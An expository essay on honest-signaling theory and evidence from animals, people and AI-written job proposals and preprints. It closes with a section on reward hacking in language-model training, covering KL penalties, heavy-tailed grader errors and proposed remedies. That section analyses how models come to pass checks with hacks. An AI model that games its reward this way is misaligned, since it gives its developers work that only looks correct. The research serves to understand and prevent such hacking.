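Inflation does not always make a signal uninformative. In Spence's game with variable education, any threshold between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups of workers. If the cost of a unit halves for both groups, the threshold must lie between 2 and 4. An employer who doubles the requirement from 1.5 to 3 can tell the groups apart as well as before, and meeting it still costs the more productive workers 0.75. But if a new technology lowers the cost of a unit to 0.1 for everyone, no threshold separates the groups. Raising the threshold can therefore compensate for a cheaper signal only if the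 signal remains harder for worse signalers to produce and its level can still be increased.

An index can also be interpreted in two ways using the three rates. In the first, Δm is close to zero. The signal's marginal cost is high and never falls, so signalers could exaggerate but would lose more than they gained, and the index is an ordinary costly signal. In the second, Δs is close to zero because signalers cannot change the level of the signal, whatever cost they bear, so cost has nothing to do with its honesty. To show that a signal is an index in the second sense, biologists would have to find what limits its growth and show that this limit is unrelated to the cost of production.

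Harris offers this as a way of sorting models and gives no measured rates for any species. He also notes in the commentary that even when marginal cost is fixed, receivers' errors in perceiving signals could start a treadmill. He does show that Grafen's proof and McCoy and Haig's argument are compatible, because the proof describes what happens while costs stay fixed and the treadmill depends on how long they stay that way.

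### A sudden fall in the cost of writing

Researchers can rarely watch a signal's cost fall during evolution, but generative AI made one kind of signal, competent and relevant writing, almost effortless within a few months. Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied the effect on Freelancer.com, using about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024 and the 2.7 million applications to them. Each application included a short written proposal and a price, usually between $30 and $250.

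Galdin and Silbert measured the signal by having a language model score proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the applicant had read the job description and understood the task. Criteria about tailoring the proposal to the job counted double, and a proposal that nearly copied another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. On a small sample, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first look at the job and the submission of the application.

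Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, proposals worked like Spence's certificate. When the same worker spent longer on a proposal, it tended to score higher. Among workers who were hired, each extra point on the 18-point scale was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. Employers also responded to the signal, and a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67. The average proposal took only about a minute and a half, so the signal was informative even though it took honest workers little time.

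In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that writes proposals automatically. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among proposals written with the tool, the ones workers spent more time on scored lower. By the spring and summer of 2024, a better proposal no longer predicted a five-star rating, while effort predicted it almost as well as before. But employers can't see effort, and they could no longer infer it from the proposal. The value of a proposal one standard deviation better fell to $14.85.

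Before ChatGPT, a proposal scoring three points higher raised the chance of being hired by 30% to 40%. This effect began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after the platform introduced its tool. In Harris's terms, the marginal cost of the signal fell sharply, and employers' preference for it weakened within months. Demanding even better proposals would probably not have helped, since higher scores no longer went with better ratings. About half of the automatically written proposals scored above 12, in the range where hiring rates had risen sharply before ChatGPT.

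These comparisons are observational, and language models may also have changed the jobs on offer or the people applying. Galdin and Silbert's simulated market isolates the effect of losing the signal. The loss shifted jobs from the most able workers to the least able, and lowered average wages by 5% and workers' total gains by 4%. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower wages roughly made up for hiring less able people. The combined gains of both sides fell by only 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time on proposals. The signal strongly affected who got hired but added little to the market's total value, which recalls Bergstrom and Lachmann's question of whether honest signaling is worthwhile.

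Scientific writing has changed in a similar way. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. They used word patterns in the abstracts to detect which papers had help from a language model. Researchers who began using one then posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the preprint server, than similar researchers who did not.

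Kusumegi and colleagues measured writing complexity by sentence and word length, and used publication in a journal or conference as a proxy for quality. Among papers from 2023 onward, more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication if the paper showed no signs of AI help, and a lower chance if it did. The same pattern appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference, which included rejected papers.

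The study does not show that AI caused the reversal. Weaker researchers may have relied on it more, the detection method misses heavily edited text, and publication is an imperfect measure of quality. A reversed correlation still carries information. A reviewer who knew which papers had AI help could read complex writing as a good sign in some and a bad sign in others, but one who didn't know would have to average the two. Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors to rely more on authors' reputations and institutions as a result, which would hurt the newcomers that AI might otherwise help.

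In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most long-term trends in vocabulary, structure and topics continued after 2022 with few detectable breaks. This doesn't contradict the reversal, because they did not test whether writing still indicates quality, and a signal can lose its meaning while its average level barely changes. One of their findings resembles a small turn of the treadmill. The word "delve" was rare before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025, which they consider consistent with both updated models and growing public awareness of AI-written text.

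### Honest on average

The main reply to the treadmill is that receivers are also under selection. If a signal carried no information, receivers who ignored it would do better than those who responded. Signalers would then gain nothing from sending it, and it would disappear. So a signal that lasts must be informative often enough to make responding worthwhile. Harris likewise notes, citing a 1993 paper by Johnstone and Grafen, that a preference for a partly reliable signal can be stable. On this view, signals need only be honest on average, and some cheating is normal.

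"On average" has to account for the stakes. Suppose that a bird loses 1 unit by fleeing from an alarm call and 100 by ignoring a true one. It should flee even if only one alarm in fifty is true, because it would lose an average of 2 units per alarm by ignoring them all. Most of the signals it responds to would then be false. The reply is also weaker in mate choice, where a female can benefit from an uninformative preference as long as other females share it. McCoy and Haig expect aesthetic residue in that situation.

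Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger (2013), in *Between cheap and costly signals*, propose that many animal signals are permanently partly honest and partly deceptive. The job-market game had such a hybrid equilibrium when the certificate cost less able applicants only 4. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, explain how a hybrid equilibrium works in the Sir Philip Sidney game.

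Suppose the numbers for that game are the same as before, except that only one soldier in ten is needy and asking for water costs 0.1. A thirsty soldier gains 0.2 by getting the water, after allowing for the risk to his brother, so a cost of 0.1 is too low to keep him honest. If only needy soldiers asked, Sidney would grant every request. Thirsty soldiers would then start asking. If all of them did, only one request in ten would come from a needy soldier, and Sidney would do best to refuse them all. Asking would no longer be worth its cost, thirsty soldiers would stop, and Sidney would again have reason to grant requests.

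The cycle has a balance point at which, of 100 soldiers, all 10 needy ones and 50 of the 90 thirsty ones ask, and Sidney grants half of the requests at random. A thirsty soldier then expects to gain 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 by asking, which equals the cost of asking. One request in six comes from a needy soldier, which makes Sidney indifferent between giving and refusing. Giving costs him 0.2 and saves his brother 0.4 on average, which Sidney values at half. In Kane and Zollman's model, a population that starts away from the balance point can circle around it indefinitely, so honesty rises and falls without becoming universal or disappearing.

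The signal is informative at this point, since a soldier who asks is more likely to be needy than one chosen at random. But Sidney gains nothing from it, because he does equally well whether he grants or refuses a request. The same was true of the employer in the earlier example. A signal can therefore persist and be honest on average, yet be useless to the receiver as a proxy.

Once a signal's cost is low enough for the partly honest equilibrium, lowering it further makes receivers respond less often without making the signal less informative. If asking costs 0.02 instead of 0.1, Sidney has to grant only one request in ten to keep thirsty soldiers indifferent, but needy soldiers still make up one in six of those who ask. Employers on Freelancer.com did respond less, but proposals also stopped predicting good work. So that market seems either to have gone beyond the partly honest equilibrium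 or not to have settled into one by 2024.

Kane and Zollman used simulations to compare how easily each kind of signaling evolves. They generated 1,000 random versions of the game in which costly, fully honest signaling was possible, and ran each from 1,000 random starting populations. In almost half of the games, hardly any starting population evolved fully honest signaling. In a matching set of games with less costly signals, partly honest signaling evolved much more often, especially when the cost was low but not close to zero. It also evolved more often than fully honest signaling when signalers could choose between a low-cost and a high-cost signal. Wagner, in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, likewise found that populations playing Spence's game are unlikely to evolve full separation, while partly informative mixtures are very important. These results depend on how the simulations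 draw their random games and populations, but they help address how a population would ever reach an honest equilibrium, a question Grafen's proof left open.

It is harder to tell whether real animals behave this way. The model predicts that parents sometimes refuse to feed a begging chick that is indistinguishable from one they feed. Hugh Drummond, a biologist who studies blue-footed boobies, told Quanta Magazine (*Hunger Game*, 2013) that parents do ignore intense begging for up to 20 minutes and then suddenly feed the chick. But they might only be waiting until the food is digested enough to bring back up.

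## What experiments on animals and people show

Each view of honest signaling rests on a consistent argument, so it takes measurements to show which describes real signalers. Experiments could help answer four questions on which the views disagree.

| Question | Handicap principle | Trade-offs | Indices | Proxy treadmill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do honest signalers pay a net cost? | Yes, a large one | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Less and less, as cheaper methods spread |
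| Does the same signal cost worse signalers more? | Yes | Yes, or else they gain less from it | They cannot produce it | Only until they find a cheap way to fake it |
| Do others make cheats pay? | They need not, because the signal is already costly | They may | They need not | They try, but signalers find ways around it |
| How common is cheating? | Rare | Common where good and poor signalers face the same trade-off | Almost absent | Common |

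### Do honest signalers pay a net cost?

The peacock's train is the standard example of a handicap, so biologists have tried to measure the cost of carrying it. Graham Askew (2014) measured how quickly peacocks gained speed and height at take-off, before and after he removed their trains, and found no significant difference. The train doubled one kind of drag, but that drag accounted for only about 0.1% of the power needed for flight. Thavarajah and colleagues (2016) found that peacocks with trains used no more energy to move on the ground than peacocks without them. Számadó and colleagues treat both studies as evidence against the handicap principle, along with research on bowerbirds' displays and nestlings' begging calls.

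These results weaken the usual account of the peacock's train, but they concern energetic cost, the energy an animal uses to produce or carry a signal. The theories are about fitness cost, the number of surviving offspring the animal loses by signaling. Suppose two birds each use 20 kilojoules a day on singing. One replaces the energy with ten minutes of safe feeding. The other has to feed for longer in the open, which lowers its chance of surviving the season from 0.8 to 0.6. Both use the same energy, but only the second loses fitness through lower survival. Similarly, a train that took no energy to carry could still reduce a peacock's fitness by helping predators find it.

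Penn and Számadó report that researchers have often measured energy as a stand-in for fitness, but very few have tried to test Grafen's model. Male nursery web spiders illustrate the gap between energy and fitness. They court females with a gift, usually an insect wrapped in silk. *Plasticity of vibratory courtship in response to nuptial gift quality* (Oberweiser, Hébert and Eberhard, 2026) cites research showing that carrying the gift slows a male down and raises his metabolism. We can't tell from either measurement whether he dies sooner. He also gains from the gift, because females are more likely to accept males that have one.

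Malte Andersson's 1982 experiment on long-tailed widowbirds came closer to measuring fitness. Males of this African species have tails about half a meter long. Andersson shortened some tails, lengthened others by gluing on pieces of feather, and counted the new nests in each male's territory. Males with lengthened tails attracted the most females. Számadó and colleagues argue that this result contradicts the handicap principle because it shows that a large signal is a beneficial investment.

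But Grafen's model predicts the same result. In that model, a male who exaggerates gains matings but loses more through lower survival, and a researcher who counted only his mates would miss the loss.

To measure both, researchers would have to alter signals, follow the males until they died and count all their offspring. They would also need the right comparison. A widowbird with a shortened tail may survive better but lose matings because females underestimate him. Comparing him with a normal male shows whether signaling increases a male's fitness overall, given what females prefer. To measure how much fitness males lose because females can't see their quality directly, researchers would instead have to compare signaling males with males whose quality females already knew, which would be hard to arrange in the wild.

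Researchers also cannot settle the matter by checking whether more costly signals are more honest. For example, they might run two studies of Spence's certificates, with the job worth 10 in both. The first study compares a market where the certificate costs able applicants 2 and less able ones 12 with a market where it costs everyone 8. The certificate in the first market is the honest one, and its buyers pay less. The second study compares a market with costs of 8 and 12 with a market with costs of 2 and 4. The certificate in the first market is again the honest one, but its buyers pay more. Researchers would therefore find opposite correlations between cost and honesty, although the same rule produced both. In each study, the honest certificate is the one that would cost less able applicants more than the job is worth, so none of them buys it and nobody pays that cost.

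A correlation within one species can mislead in the same way. Oberweiser and colleagues tested 39 male spiders three times each, with no gift, a medium fly and a large fly, and recorded their courtship vibrations. They expected males with heavier gifts to put more effort into courtship, and wrote that such a correlation would be an example of honest signaling. Males did court for longer with a gift, but no longer with a large fly than with a medium one. The vibrations became more regular as the gift got heavier, but nothing else changed with its weight.

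Even a strong correlation would have shown only how males divide their effort between two signals. The researchers supplied the flies, so the size of a gift did not depend mainly on how well the male could hunt. To learn what keeps courtship honest, they would have needed to test what happens to a low-quality male that courts like a high-quality one.

### Does the same signal cost worse signalers more?

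A proper test of this question has to put large signals on poor males because, as Grafen warned, comparing males with large and small signals can't answer it. The test also has to measure survival or reproduction. Penn and Számadó, citing a 2001 review by Janne Kotiaho, say that even simple survival costs are less well documented than biologists generally assume.

The way researchers calculate a signal's cost also matters. Suppose that lengthening a male's tail lowers survival from 0.6 to 0.3 in good males and from 0.4 to 0.1 in poor males. Both lose 0.3, so a researcher who subtracts will find the same cost for both. But good males have lost half of their survival and poor males three-quarters. If the longer tail triples mating success, and fitness is survival times mating success, the fitness of good males rises by 50% and that of poor males falls by 25%, so the signal still separates them.

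In the best-known test of this kind, Anders Møller and Florentino de Lope (1994) shortened the long outer tail feathers of some male barn swallows and lengthened those of others. Lengthened tails reduced survival, but males with naturally long tails coped better with the extra length. This is good evidence that a long tail burdens low-quality males more than high-quality ones. It doesn't show whether a tail that matches a male's quality does him much harm, so it fits both the handicap principle and the trade-off view.

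The design also does not quite test Grafen's condition, which compares the cost of a further increase for good and poor males that are already sending the same signal. If researchers add 2 cm to every tail, a male with a 10 cm tail ends up with 12 cm and a male with a 12 cm tail with 14 cm, so their signals still differ. To test the condition directly, researchers would have to give both males tails of 12 cm and of 14 cm at different times, or do the same with matched groups, and compare the proportional loss. A glued feather may also be a greater burden than a grown one, because the rest of the bird has not developed to carry it.

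Among fiddler crabs, natural injuries give stronger and weaker males the same signal. A male fiddler crab has one enormous claw, which he waves at females and uses to fight other males. He can shed it to escape a predator, and then grows another. Reaney, Milner and colleagues (2008) studied this in *Uca mjoebergi* in *The effects of claw regeneration on territory ownership and mating success*. A regrown claw is lighter and more slender than an original of the same length, often lacks teeth, and is weaker in a fight. But neither males nor females could tell the two kinds of claw apart by sight.

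Reaney and colleagues watched 27 pairs of neighbors of similar size, one with a regrown claw and one with an original, until one lost his burrow. In 20 pairs, the male with the regrown claw lost his burrow first. They also took 44 such pairs from their burrows and released them to find new ones. Of the males with original claws, 30 took a burrow from another male. Most males with regrown claws avoided such fights, and 26 evicted a female or moved into an empty burrow.

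Females approached males with regrown claws more often than other males, but none of the 33 observed matings was with a male that had a regrown claw. These males made up 7.4% of the population, so they would have had about two or three of the matings if claw type made no difference. Reaney and colleagues report the shortfall as statistically significant, but an exact calculation gives weaker evidence, with about an 8% probability of seeing no such matings by chance alone. They attribute the shortfall to females inspecting a male's burrow before mating, and to weaker males ending up with worse burrows.

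If that is right, the claw benefits a weaker male less because he can't hold the territory he needs to turn a female's interest into a mating, though it is no heavier a burden to him than to a stronger male. A study that compared only the burdens would miss this difference. This fits the trade-off view better than the handicap principle. But a male that has lost a claw has little choice about what grows back, so the experiment doesn't show what stops intact males from growing larger but weaker claws.

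### Do others make cheats pay?

Producing some signals, such as the black marks on the yellow faces of European paper wasps, seems to take too few resources to deter anyone. Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale (2004) found that these marks indicate how dominant a wasp is. When they painted wasps' faces so that the marks no longer matched the wasps' real standing, rivals treated those wasps more aggressively, as would be expected if social punishment, rather than the resources needed to make the pigment, keeps the marks honest.

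To find out what sets off the aggression, Tibbetts and Amanda Izzo (2010) later altered the faces of some wasps and used a hormone treatment to change the behavior of others. The extra aggression depended on a mismatch between how a wasp looked and how it behaved. A rival therefore doesn't need to see a wasp's hidden quality, because it can respond when a wasp looks strong but doesn't act like it.

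The marks may not work this way everywhere. Jonathan Green and Jeremy Field (2011) studied the same species in Spain and found no evidence that wasps there use the marks to judge one another. Even where wasps do, neither an hour of extra aggression nor the energy spent is a measure of fitness. The missing experiment would need to release painted wasps into wild colonies, count how many offspring they and their unpainted rivals leave, and measure what the aggressors lose.

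Among fiddler crabs, cheats can do badly even when rivals don't single them out. Over half an hour, wandering males challenged 28 of 77 males with regrown claws and 27 of 86 males with original claws, not a significant difference. The males with regrown claws still lost their burrows sooner. Ordinary challenges seem to be enough to expose a weak claw, because rivals fight over burrows whether or not they suspect a bluff.

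Female nursery web spiders (*Pisaura mirabilis*) can respond directly when a male cheats with his mating gift. Some males wrap the leftovers of their own meal or a piece of plant in silk instead of a fresh insect. *Silk wrapping of nuptial gifts aids cheating behaviour in male spiders* (Ghislandi, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes earlier findings that females accept worthless gifts about as readily as genuine ones, because the silk hides the contents. But matings with worthless gifts are about 20% shorter on average and fertilize fewer eggs, probably because the female breaks off once she has eaten through the silk.

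*Worthless donations*, a study of Danish spiders, suggests that this loss, together with the cost of making any gift, may explain why genuine gifts persist. The female only has to stop mating when the food runs out, and she loses almost nothing by doing so. She doesn't need to attack a cheat or remember him. Males can partly counter this by adding silk, which takes the female longer to get through and so gives the male more time. Ghislandi and colleagues found more silk on worthless gifts than on genuine ones, both in the field and in the laboratory.

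### How common is cheating?

Writers often quote high percentages for fiddler crabs and nursery web spiders, but it isn't always clear what they are percentages of. McCoy and Haig write that 44% of male *Uca annulipes* that lose their large claw grow a large but fragile replacement. The figure comes from a study by Patricia Backwell and colleagues (2000), where it is the proportion of all males in a population that may have such a claw. That would mean crabs meet bluffers much more often than McCoy and Haig's version implies.

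Ghislandi and colleagues opened 113 gifts taken from wild male spiders near Munich and found dried-out prey, leftovers or plant parts in 66 of them (58%). In the laboratory, they gave each male a live cricket and scored the gift by how much weight the cricket had lost to the male's feeding before he wrapped it. McCoy and Haig report worthless gifts in 58% of field trials and 85% of laboratory trials, but the 58% comes from the gifts collected in the wild, not from trials. The two percentages measure different things, and the 85% depends on how much a male may eat before his gift counts as worthless.

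| Species | What researchers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler crab *Uca annulipes* | Males with a regrown claw | Up to 44% | Backwell and colleagues |
| Fiddler crab *Uca mjoebergi* | Males with a regrown claw | 7.4% | Reaney and colleagues |
| Nursery web spider *Pisaura mirabilis* | Worthless gifts among those carried by wild males | 58% | Ghislandi and colleagues |
| Gift-giving spider *Paratrechalea ornata*, Minas | Worthless gifts among those carried by wild males | 38% | Albo and colleagues |
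| Gift-giving spider *Paratrechalea ornata*, Queguay | Worthless gifts among those carried by wild males | 96% | Albo and colleagues |

The last two rows come from *Stressful environments favor deceptive alternative mating tactics to become dominant* (Albo, Pavón-Peláez and colleagues, 2023). The study compared two populations, at Minas and Queguay, of a South American spider whose males also wrap their gifts in silk. Insects were about six times as plentiful at Minas, which suggests that males at Queguay cheat because they can't spare the food.

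The laboratory results complicate that explanation. When Albo and colleagues raised males on plentiful food, 95% of those from Minas offered worthless gifts, compared with 60% of those raised on little food. Males from Queguay offered them in 84% to 89% of cases on either diet. Hunger doesn't explain the nursery web spiders' gifts either. Ghislandi and colleagues found that wild males with worthless gifts were in no worse condition than other males, and that in the laboratory, well-fed males ate about as much of their gifts as poorly fed ones.

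Some males cheat even when they have something better to give. In *Beyond the prey*, Pavón-Peláez, Franco-Trecu and colleagues (2022) let 18 male *Paratrechalea ornata* court a series of females, with prey available each time. About 20% of the males made worthless gifts, and they used more silk on them. A handicap theorist would expect worthless gifts mainly from males that can't provide better ones, so these results count against reading the gift as a handicap. They fit the trade-off view better, because on that view a male who keeps the food and loses little by cheating should cheat whatever his condition.

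Cheating may be so much more common at Queguay because females there lose less by it. Albo and colleagues mated each female twice, first with a male that had a worthless gift and then with a male that had either a worthless or a nutritive one. At Minas, females that received two worthless gifts laid fewer eggs and had fewer young than those whose second gift was nutritive. At Queguay, the type of second gift did not affect either number. The content of the gift did not determine which male fathered the young in either population. Females at Queguay therefore have little reason to become more selective.

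The gifts at Queguay are hard to reconcile with the argument that a signal must be honest on average to last. Wrapped gifts there almost never contain food, yet males still make them and females still accept them. Számadó and colleagues, however, say that signals can persist without being honest even on average. The gift may also have other uses, since the silk itself seems to attract females. But the case doesn't fit the proxy treadmill either, because the females don't appear to have raised their standards or added a new test.

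We can't tell from these figures how common cheating is among animals in general, since biologists chose these species partly because they knew or suspected that males cheat. McCoy and Haig point out that most known deceptive signals come from small animals that are easy to observe and manipulate. For a fair estimate, researchers would need to choose a set of signals before knowing whether any were deceptive, and independently measure the quality behind each one. They would also have to agree on whether cheating includes a crab regrowing a weak claw, as any injured crab does, or only cases like the spider that eats the cricket before wrapping it, when it had a genuine gift to offer.

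### A game with people

An experimenter can set what it costs a student to send a symbol on a screen, but not what a longer tail costs a widowbird. In a 2022 experiment, Számadó and colleagues used this control to vary the cost to honest signalers separately from whether a signal cost low-quality signalers more. Timothy Polnaszek and David Stephens had run a signaling game with blue jays in 2014 and found that honesty lasted when costs were high and disappeared when they were low. But both the handicap principle and the trade-off view can explain that result if the higher cost also applied to false signals.

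The participants were 196 students in Budapest. In each round, the computer made half of them signalers and half receivers, and assigned each signaler high or low quality. The signaler chose one of two symbols. The receiver saw the symbol but not the quality, and decided whether to hand over a resource. A signaler who got the resource earned 1,200 forints. A receiver earned the same amount for giving it to a high-quality signaler or refusing it to a low-quality one. The instructions used colors and neutral symbols and never mentioned quality. Both players learned the result after each round. Each game lasted 20 rounds. At the end, students received 1,000 forints for taking part plus their earnings from one round chosen at random.

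In most of the nine treatments, one symbol, which we can call the strong signal, cost more than the other. Each group of students played three treatments. Depending on the treatment, high-quality signalers paid 100 forints for the strong signal, paid nothing, or received 100 forints for using it. Each of these conditions was combined with three ways of setting the extra cost of the strong signal over the weak one.

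| Condition | Extra cost for low quality | Extra cost for high quality | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade-off | 0 | 0 | 49% | 48% |
| Same trade-off for both | 1,500 | 1,500 | 56% | 52% |
| Condition-dependent trade-off | 1,500 | 200 | 71% | 58% |

Signals were honest 59% of the time when the strong signal earned high-quality signalers money, 57% when it was free and 60% when it cost them money, and these differences were not statistically significant. Honesty was highest when the trade-off was condition-dependent and the strong signal earned high-quality signalers money. Receivers did better than chance only when the trade-off was condition-dependent.

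In the condition-dependent treatments, receivers gave the resource after 80% of strong signals and 36% of weak ones, so choosing the strong signal raised a signaler's expected earnings by about 530 forints. High-quality signalers paid an extra 200 forints for the strong signal and gained about 330 on average, while low-quality signalers would have paid an extra 1,500 and lost about 970. By the last rounds, more than 90% of low-quality signalers were choosing the weak signal, but only about 65% of high-quality signalers were choosing the strong one. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from high-quality signalers choosing the weak signal, rather than from low-quality signalers bluffing.

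The experiment is strong evidence that honest signals need not cost honest signalers anything. It is weaker evidence about how much cost matters compared with trade-offs, because it varied the two by very different amounts. The price high-quality signalers paid for the strong signal varied by only 200 forints across treatments, while the extra cost of the strong signal varied by up to 1,500. Honest signalers never paid more than a twelfth of the prize, so the results don't show what a large cost would do.

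The experiment was also unfair to the handicap principle in one treatment, where high-quality signalers paid 100 forints whichever symbol they chose and low-quality signalers paid nothing for either. Számadó and colleagues say the handicap principle predicts honesty there. Zahavi would probably have disagreed, since neither symbol was a handicap that a low-quality signaler had to avoid. The two condition-dependent treatments in which honest signalers paid nothing or made money were fairer tests, and the handicap principle failed both.

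When the strong signal cost both types an extra 1,500 forints, neither could profit from it, so both should have chosen the weak one. To the researchers' surprise, high-quality signalers chose the strong signal more often than low-quality ones did, and receivers rewarded it. The payoffs may explain this. High-quality signalers in these treatments received up to 1,600 forints for the weak signal, so they could choose the strong one, win the resource and still end the round with at least 1,100. A low-quality signaler who did the same ended up 300 forints in debt. People who dislike losses might treat these outcomes very differently, even though both signalers gave up the same amount. If so, the students' choices depended partly on whether they could afford the signal, a factor the equilibrium models leave out.

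Számadó and colleagues mention other reasons why the results were not cleaner. The students switched roles from round to round, so everyone had some interest in honest signaling, which benefits both receivers and high-quality signalers. Many people also dislike lying even when it pays, and 20 rounds may have been too few to learn the game, especially when the best signal paid its user. A hybrid equilibrium is a less likely explanation for the condition-dependent treatments, because a low-quality signaler who bluffed in them lost 300 forints even if the receiver believed the bluff.

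## Can faking a reward be made costly for an AI?

### Who bears the cost

A widowbird that grows too long a tail is burdened by it whether or not anyone measures the tail. Students in the Budapest game lost money for sending a false signal only because the experimenters deducted it. An AI model in training is in the same position as the students, because training responds only to the score. If a faked answer takes twice as much computation as an honest one, the company has a larger electricity bill, but training reinforces the faked answer just as strongly unless the score includes a penalty for computation.

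*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* nevertheless explains many hacks by their low cost, since making an answer longer or more deferential is cheaper than reasoning better. "Cheaper" here must mean easier for training to find. Training can reinforce only what the model already tries, so a hack that appears once in 100,000 attempts may take a long time to spread. But unlike the daily burden of the widowbird's tail, this difficulty ends once training has found the hack.

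Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function with an employment contract. Training rewards an AI only for a proxy of the goal its designers set, so the AI can end up in conflict with them much as an employee can with an employer. This is why an AI needs incentives even though, unlike an employee, it doesn't arrive with interests of its own.

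A developer who wants faking to be costly therefore has to subtract something from the score when the model fakes. Under the condition from Spence's game, faking must cost more than it gains and honest work must cost less than it gains, so subtracting the same amount from every answer won't work. The developer needs another proxy to distinguish faking from honest work.

### A charge for every change

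When developers train a model on human feedback, they usually subtract a penalty from the reward for straying from the original model. This Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty is the best known in AI training, and it applies whether or not the model is faking, so developers don't need to detect faking. To calculate it, they divide the new model's probability of giving a response by the original model's, take the logarithm, and average over the new model's responses. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times this average, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The reasoning is that a grader is most accurate on responses like the original model's, so the new model should stay fairly close to them.

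The best strategy under this penalty has a simple form. If the original model gives a response with probability π₀, the trained model gives it with a probability proportional to

π₀ · e^(reward/β)

Suppose the original model solves a problem honestly 20% of the time, passes the check with a hack 2% of the time, and otherwise fails. The check gives 1 to an honest solution or a hack and 0 to a failure.

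| Strength of penalty | Honest solutions | Hacks | Failures | Hacks among rewarded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% | 2% | 78% | 9.1% |
| β = 1 | 39.5% | 3.9% | 56.6% | 9.1% |
| β = 0.5 | 61.4% | 6.1% | 32.4% | 9.1% |
| β = 0.2 | 88.8% | 8.9% | 2.3% | 9.1% |

The KL penalty depends on how much more often the trained model gives a response than the original model did, so an honest solution and a hack that earn the same reward become more common by the same factor. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this known result as its baseline. In signaling theory's terms, the penalty is a uniform cost. It holds back hacks that the original model hardly ever used, but it holds back equally rare honest methods just as strongly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the related objection that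 the penalty limits how much the model can learn.

If a hack receives a higher reward than honest work, hacks make up a larger share of rewarded answers. With a reward of 1.2 for the hack, that share rises to 21% at β = 0.2 and to 85% at β = 0.05. A strong penalty keeps hacks rarer, but only by also keeping the model's failure rate close to its original level.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether such a penalty can guarantee a good result when the reward contains errors. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the grader's error. The answer depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, so very large values are rare but not extremely rare.

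Kwa and colleagues proved that, for any heavy-tailed distribution of rewards, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL penalty. For example, suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the original model, for an average of 1.5. A new model behaves exactly like the original except that it produces rewards above t with probability 10/t.

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | Average reward | KL divergence |
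|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 16.5 | 0.0003 |

As t rises, the jackpots get rarer but larger, so the average reward stays the same. Each jackpot incurs a penalty that grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely jackpots have become, so the average penalty shrinks as they get rarer. If the jackpots are grader errors, the average reward rises elevenfold while the responses hardly improve. With a light tail, such as a probability of e^(−t) of exceeding t, the penalty for the same strategy stays at about 10 however high t is.

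More encouragingly, Kwa and colleagues also proved that if true value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value of the best strategy without limit. They tested two reward models, which are graders trained on human preferences, on tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Even the best text from a search for extreme scores would have added less than 0.03 to the average reward if used 1% of the time, for a KL divergence of more than 13.

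That seems to make the heavy-tailed case unlikely, at least for those graders. The assumption that a grader's errors are independent of quality is more doubtful. Suppose a grader scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on middling ones, though these errors average zero at every level of quality. The highest scores will then mostly go to middling answers with lucky errors, so strong selection for the score picks middling answers even though all the tails are light. Earlier experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had found that true quality fell as optimization continued, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this kind of dependence was the cause. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot fully explain why training on human feedback works.

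Later work changes the penalty so that it weighs more heavily on jackpots. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence. One version averages how many times more likely the responses have become and then takes the logarithm, so a few enormous ratios dominate. In the example above, it rises from 11.5 to 18.4 as t goes from a thousand to a million, while the KL divergence almost vanishes. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of heavy tails, limiting this divergence also limits how far the proxy reward can rise. They then trained a small language model on rewards they had made heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. With the stricter penalties, a stronger grader's scores tracked the training reward more steadily than with KL. The experiment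 shows that the remedy works on heavy tails the researchers created, since ordinary reward models seemed light-tailed to them too.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) ties the strength of the penalty to how good the proxy is. The penalty applies to both the situations the model gets into and the actions it takes, and maximizing the proxy minus this penalty provably improves the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* restates the penalty's weight as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy and r is its correlation with the true reward under the original model. A perfect proxy needs no penalty, and one with a correlation of 0.6 needs a weight of 0.8σ. In several test environments built to be hackable, this penalty did better than one on actions alone. But a developer has to know r to set the weight, which requires measuring the true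 reward on at least some of the original model's behavior.

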